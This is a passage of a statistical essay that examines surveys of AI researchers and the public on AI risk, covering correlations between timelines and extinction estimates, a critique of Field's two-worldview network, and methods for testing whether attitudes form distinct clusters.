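| FAOL date, and extinction at any time | 368 | 0.10 | 184 | 0.14 |
| FAOL date, and extinction within 100 years | 182 | 0.15 | 91 | 0.21 |
| HLMI date, and takeoff | 174 | 0.15 | 87 | 0.21 |
| Takeoff, and extinction within 100 years | 66 | 0.24 | Same format for everyone | |

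These are estimates, but anyone can compute exact counts from the public data, which Adamczewski includes with his open-source code. The true counts should be close unless many of the same people gave unusable answers to both questions.

Some pairs of questions have few or no respondents in common. Each person estimated dates for four of 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. If AI Impacts drew the four at random, only about 20 people gave usable answers for both tasks in any particular pair. Nobody can calculate the correlation between HLMI and FAOL dates, because the two questions went to different participants, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

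A researcher can recover most of the lost sample by combining versions. Two milestones, two timing formats and three extinction questions make 12 combinations, and each respondent belongs to only one of them. The researcher calculates a rank correlation within each combination, reverses the sign where necessary so that a positive number always means that earlier dates go with higher risk, and applies the Fisher transformation. The weighted average is

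average z = Σ(n − 3)z / Σ(n − 3)

This correlation uses about 2,360 people and has a margin of error of 0.04. It compares people only with others who saw the same versions of the questions, so the 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL can't distort it.

The average is useful only if the 12 correlations are similar. To check, the researcher adds up (n − 3)(z − average z)² across the combinations. If the true correlation is the same in all of them, the total should be around 11 and exceed 19.7 only about one time in twenty. A larger total would mean that the link between timelines and risk depends on the wording, which a single average would hide.

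AI Impacts has published its 2024 survey round in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. If that round used the same proportions as in 2023, only about 104 people answered both the FAOL question and the question about extinction within 100 years, or 52 in each format. But the combined method would still have a margin of error of about 0.05. A researcher could therefore search dozens of pairs of beliefs in the 2023 data for correlations, write down the ones that look real, and test only those on the 2024 answers.

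## When do correlated answers amount to distinct worldviews?

Even a precisely measured correlation doesn't show whether people fall into separate groups. Field claims that AI experts do, clustering into two worldviews, one that sees AI as a "controllable tool" and one that sees it as an "uncontrollable agent". If he is right, you could predict most of what a person thinks about AI risk from their worldview. But his evidence is about which statements go together, and statements can form two clusters even if the people rating them don't fall into separate groups.

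### How Field arrived at two camps

Field recruited mainly from authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He reports that 66% of his 111 respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship program in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. The percentages match 57, 14 and 8 people out of 86 rather than 111, probably because only 87 respondents reached the last third of the questionnaire.

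Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections to AI safety from transcripts of 42 interviews with AI experts, then reworded the top nine as survey statements. Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Six of the nine are most relevant to this section.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
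|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
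| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field then correlated the answers in pairs and drew a network. A line joins two beliefs if their correlation is at least 0.25 and has a p-value below 0.05, meaning that unrelated answers would produce a correlation that strong less than one time in twenty. The network contains a "timelines" item and the last five statements in the table, which he chose because they had the strongest correlations. The second, third and fourth statements make up the tool worldview, and the last two belong to the agent worldview. Field reports no test of whether the respondents themselves form separate groups.

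The timelines item records when people want AGI built, not when they expect it, so its links with worry are unsurprising. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it. Field's closest item to an expected date is the statement that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, which mixes a date with a judgment about worry. He describes this statement as highly correlated with other beliefs but leaves it out of the network.

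### One scale can look like two worldviews

Suppose experts differ only along one scale, from unworried to worried, with no distinct camps. Unworried people will tend to accept all three tool statements, and worried people will tend to accept both agent statements. Statements from the same set will therefore correlate positively, and statements from opposite sets negatively. Field's caption gives a cutoff of 0.25 and doesn't mention negative correlations. If he drew only positive ones, the statements would split into two sets even though the experts differ along a single scale.

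Agreement bias, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever they read, sharpens the split. Suppose a person's place on the scale accounts for 20% of the variance in every answer, their tendency to agree accounts for 10%, and the rest is unrelated between statements. The correlations are then

same direction: 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30

opposite directions: -0.20 + 0.10 = -0.10

With a cutoff of 0.25, the network would show every line within the two sets and none between them, even if it counted negative correlations. Field included statements from both sides, which normally helps against agreement bias but doesn't here, because agreeing with a tool statement always means being less worried. He would need to reverse the wording of some tool statements, such as "There will be AIs that we cannot turn off", so that a habit of agreeing pushed people in both directions.

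Some of the links also follow from what the statements mean. An AI with a drive for self-preservation is not a tool without drives, so anyone who accepts one statement should reject the other. Similarly, someone who thinks catastrophic risks are overstated has less reason to want researchers to be concerned about them. Yet 43% agreed that the risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. That is nearly half of those who called the risks overstated. Both answers make sense for someone who thinks the danger is real but exaggerated.

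As a further argument for robust worldviews, Field notes that respondents barely changed their ratings after reading a short passage about AI. But people with moderate views may be just as hard to persuade in five minutes as people in opposing camps.

### Choosing the strongest links afterwards

Field compared the nine statements with each other, with the timelines item, and with eight ratings of how well people knew technical terms. Those 18 measures make 153 pairs. If none of the measures were related, the strongest of the 153 correlations would typically be about 0.27 in a sample of 111, which is large enough to appear as a line in the network.

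Chance still can't account for the whole network, because only about one in 153 unrelated pairs would reach a correlation of 0.25, and Field found several links among six items. But picking the strongest links exaggerates them, so the same pairs will tend to show weaker correlations in a new sample.

Selecting the most strongly correlated statements also makes the worldviews look more comprehensive than they are. Field reports that the belief that some AIs may deserve moral concern correlated little with anything else. A network of the five most strongly linked statements therefore leaves it out, even though whether AIs can have welfare seems central to whether they are tools or agents.

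The link between knowledge and worry needs similar caution. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AIs with different goals would seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Familiarity with it correlated at -0.23 with calling the risks overstated. In size, that is below Field's cutoff for the network and well below the 0.33 needed to guard against false positives across all 153 pairs.

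### How much comes from mixing professions?

Safety researchers rejected both the claim that risks are overstated and the claim that we can always turn AIs off. Pooling them with everyone else therefore makes answers to the two statements correlate, even if they are unrelated within each profession. Field's published averages are enough to calculate how much correlation this adds, if we leave out the few people who gave another career.

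| Profession | Share | "Overstated", distance from average | "Turn off", distance from average | Share × both distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 72% | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Industry | 18% | 0.42 | -0.02 | 0.00 |
| Safety researchers | 10% | -1.58 | -1.44 | 0.23 |
| Sum | | | | 0.25 |

Dividing by the standard deviations of the two answers gives the correlation that comes from the mixture:

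0.25 / (1.19 × 1.32) = 0.16

The safety researchers' averages are all consistent with seven people, not eight, which gives a result of 0.14. The result is about 0.15 with either count, and nearly all of it comes from fewer than ten people.

The correlation within professions would be about 0.12 if the full correlation between the two statements is 0.25, the lowest value the network shows as a line, and about 0.42 if the full correlation is 0.50. The mix of professions therefore contributes to the link but may not explain all of it. Recalculating the network without the safety researchers would show whether the link holds within professions, because academics and industry respondents gave such similar answers that mixing them adds almost nothing to the correlation.

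The same seven or eight people also partly produce a pattern similar to the familiar pairing of short timelines and high risk. They were much more likely than others to think existing methods can produce AGI, so combining the professions creates a correlation of about -0.13 between that belief and calling the risks overstated.

### A smooth cloud cut in two

If thousands of people's answers to two questions follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.60, a plot of them forms one oval cloud, densest in the middle, with no gap. K-means, a popular clustering method, always returns two groups when set to find two, even from a single cloud like this. It places two centers among the points, assigns each person to the nearer center, moves each center to the average of its members, and repeats until no one changes groups.

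In this case, k-means cuts the oval across the middle, creating halves whose averages differ by a large 1.4 standard deviations on both questions. The cut itself lowers the correlation within each half to 0.18, so the drop doesn't show that the groups explain most of the link. A weak correlation within groups is good evidence for real groups only when something other than the answers, such as profession, defines them.

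The groups would also pass a simple replication, because a second sample from the same population would form another oval and k-means would cut it in nearly the same place. Researchers need to check the new sample for a gap between the groups, meaning that few people have answers near the boundary.

Two distinct groups can produce the same correlation of 0.60, even with no correlation inside either group, if they are equally large and their averages are about 2.4 within-group standard deviations apart on each question. Since the correlation is consistent with either one group or two, distinguishing between them requires a test whose possible results include "one group".

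### Tests that can answer "one group"

One common measure is the silhouette score. For each person, it compares *a*, the average distance to members of their own cluster, with *b*, the average distance to members of the nearest other cluster:

silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

A person deep inside a distinct cluster scores close to 1, and someone on the boundary scores about 0. Researchers often treat an average of 0.5 or more as evidence of clusters. In *Statistical power for cluster analysis*, Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle (2022) simulated data with known groups to see how often this rule detects them. They measured separation as the distance between group centers, in within-group standard deviations. These are the results for 80 people in two equal groups.

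| Separation | k-means finds clusters | Fuzzy clustering finds clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 12% |
| 3 | 22% | 91% |
| 4 | 98% | 100% |

Fuzzy clustering suits overlapping groups because it lets a person belong partly to each. Dalmaijer and colleagues recommend 20 to 30 people per expected group, and found that adding more hardly helps if the groups are too close together. Small groups are harder to find. K-means needed a separation of about 5 when one group made up only 10% of the sample, which is roughly the share of safety researchers in Field's sample.

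The rule produced no false positives in the paper's simulations of a single group, but the answers in that group were uncorrelated, which made the test easier. If one underlying attitude fixed all of a person's answers, everyone would lie along a single line. If their positions on that line followed a bell curve, splitting it in half would give an average silhouette of about 0.55, so the rule would detect two clusters where there is only one.

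The safest comparison is with data simulated from a one-group model that has the same correlations and five-point answers as the real survey. Unless the real data look more clustered than 95% of the simulations, there is no good evidence for separate camps.

The gap statistic works on a similar principle. For each number of clusters *k*, it adds up everyone's squared distance from their cluster's center, calls the total W, and compares it with data that have no clusters:

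gap(k) = average log W in the clusterless data − log W in the real data

The researcher chooses the smallest number of clusters, *k*, after which the gap stops clearly growing, and *k* can be one. The clusterless data must be stretched in the same direction as the real data, or any strong correlation will look like clustering. Dalmaijer and colleagues also warn that the statistic suits well-separated groups, which opinions about AI may never form.

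Mixture models treat the sample as a blend of several distributions and estimate the probability that each person belongs to each one. Latent class analysis does this for answers in categories, and latent profile analysis does it for numerical scores. Both usually assume that answers are unrelated within a group. If the sample is a single population whose answers are correlated along a continuum, that assumption fails, and the model keeps adding groups along the continuum until little correlation remains within any of them. *Representing subpopulations with latent profile analysis* notes that the strictest version of the model has the same structure as k-means, and recommends comparing it with three looser versions.

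Researchers should also fit a factor model, which places people along one or more continuous scales instead of in groups. *Latent Profiles of Self-Reported Patient Privacy Protection Practices Among Hospital Healthcare Workers*, which is not about AI, shows why. It compares models by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit, penalizes complexity and is lower for better models. The BIC was 5,733 for three profiles, 5,724 for a single scale and 5,676 for two scales. The two scales largely separated positively worded questions from reverse-worded ones, so one of them may partly reflect how people respond to wording.

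### Could Field's sample have revealed two camps?

The separation between two camps grows with the number of statements. If two equally sized camps differ by *d* standard deviations on each of *m* statements, their overall separation is d√m. Correlations of 0.25 would require a *d* of about 1.15, which gives a separation of 2.6 over five statements. Correlations of 0.40 would give 3.7.

A sample of 111 could therefore be large enough to reveal two camps if most of the correlations in Field's network are around 0.40, but could easily be too small if most are close to the cutoff. Asking more questions would help more than recruiting more people. If all nine statements divided the camps as well as a correlation of 0.25 implies, the separation would rise from 2.6 to 3.5.

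*A clustering approach based on neuropsychological testing* applies a rule of thumb of ten people per question per cluster to its own sample. By that rule, a survey looking for two groups needs 100 people for five statements and 180 for nine. Field's sample meets the lower figure, but only because he had already used the answers to narrow the list of statements. A new survey could fix the statements in advance, word each in both directions and add up each person's answers into one score. Two equal bell curves combine to form two humps only if their centers are more than two standard deviations apart, so a clear dip in the middle of the scores would be good evidence for camps.

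### Formal clustering of attitudes to AI

Other researchers have applied mixture models to attitudes toward AI, though mostly to everyday concerns such as privacy and jobs. The largest recent analysis, *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026), divided 5,255 American adults into four classes based on their answers to nine questions from an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey.

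| Class | Share | Typical answer about six AI risks | AI compared with human drivers (higher favors humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Mixed, with about half choosing the two lowest levels of concern | 2.32 |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned" | 2.64 |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" | 2.47 |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "Extremely concerned" | 2.42 |

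Rafe and colleagues conclude that Americans do not hold these views along a single continuum. But three of the four classes correspond to neighboring options on the answer scale, as you'd expect if a continuum were cut into pieces. The BIC kept improving up to seven classes, the most they tried. They chose four because the improvements were shrinking and the smallest of five classes would have held only 1.5% of people. The answers also remained correlated within classes for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions, contrary to the model's main assumption.

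The classes survived dropping any one question, starting the calculation from different random points, and analyzing Republicans and Democrats separately. A fourth check concerned how the classes were linked to views on driving. Classes that were only slices of a single scale could pass all four checks, none of which compares the classes with a continuous model or tests them on a new sample.

The best evidence for more than one scale is in the last column. Moderate Skeptics had the lowest opinion of AI drivers, although two other classes worried more about AI. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to trust, saying that Moderate Skeptics have the second-highest distrust of AI. But their figures put Moderate Skeptics third, at 46%, behind Extreme Alarm (79%) and Concerned Pragmatists (68%), so distrust rises with concern in these three classes. The odd driving result may still point to a second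 attitude, but having two continuous attitudes would not mean that people fall into four distinct kinds.

The most alarmed class also saw speeding, drunk driving and other road hazards as more serious than any other class did. Rafe and colleagues take this as a sign of a broader worldview about risk. But the same pattern could appear if some people tend to choose the strongest answer available, whatever the subject.

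Smaller studies have the same difficulty deciding how many groups to report. In *Latent Profiles of Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence Applications*, a survey of 590 nurses, the fit improved with each added profile up to five. One statistical test supported three profiles over two, but another didn't. The researchers chose three, partly because this produced a large middle group between low and high. *Artificial Intelligence Perceptions and Readiness Among Clinical Nurses* also reports three profiles, although the BIC was still falling at six and one test supported adding a fifth profile but not a fourth.

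*Whose AI?*, an earlier study by Bao, Krause and colleagues, found five segments among 2,700 members of the American public, compared with Rafe and colleagues' four classes. The two surveys asked different questions, and only the earlier analysis grouped people by perceived benefits as well as risks, so the mismatch doesn't refute either finding, but neither replicates the other.

Some of the reported groups may reflect how people answer surveys rather than what they believe. In *Heterogeneity in AI attitudes, anxiety, and acceptance among psychology students*, the second-largest class, with 37% of the sample, gave moderate answers to everything. *Beyond Positive or Negative* describes one group of business students who scored high on all six measures and another who scored low on nearly everything. The high-scoring group rated AI as both very capable and very threatening. This could be a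 coherent view, much like expecting powerful AI soon and fearing it, or these students could simply tend to give high ratings whatever the question.

*Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage*, a survey of 151 professionals, used k-means to produce three clusters, with silhouette scores that round to 0.50, 0.46 and 0.34. All three scores fall below the usual threshold for a reliable cluster, though the first only narrowly.

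### Optimists who think disaster is possible

ESPAI offers a different kind of evidence about AI researchers by asking them to divide 100% among possible outcomes of HLMI, from good to bad. Someone firmly in one camp would put almost all of the probability at one end. Grace and colleagues found that 64% of respondents in 2023 gave some probability to both extremes.

Of the survey's respondents, 68% were net optimists, who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Among them, 48% still gave an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at least a 5% chance. Among net pessimists, who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. Overall, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so more than half of that group were net optimists.

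The two answers are still related. When each is treated as a yes-or-no question, being a net optimist has a correlation of about -0.30 with giving disaster at least a 5% chance, partly because the answers must add up to a fixed total. A correlation of this size would be strong enough for a line in Field's network if he drew lines for negative correlations, yet a third of all respondents are both optimistic and seriously concerned.

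These figures don't rule out every kind of camp. Field's worldviews are about what AI is like, and a person could see AI as an uncontrollable agent and still expect things to turn out well. The 5% threshold also groups someone who says 5% with someone who says 80%, so it could hide a split among the more worried respondents. But there is no gap around the typical answer, where a boundary between the worried and the unworried might be expected. While 58% of the researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, only 38% gave it at least 10%, so a fifth gave it at least 5% but less than 10%.
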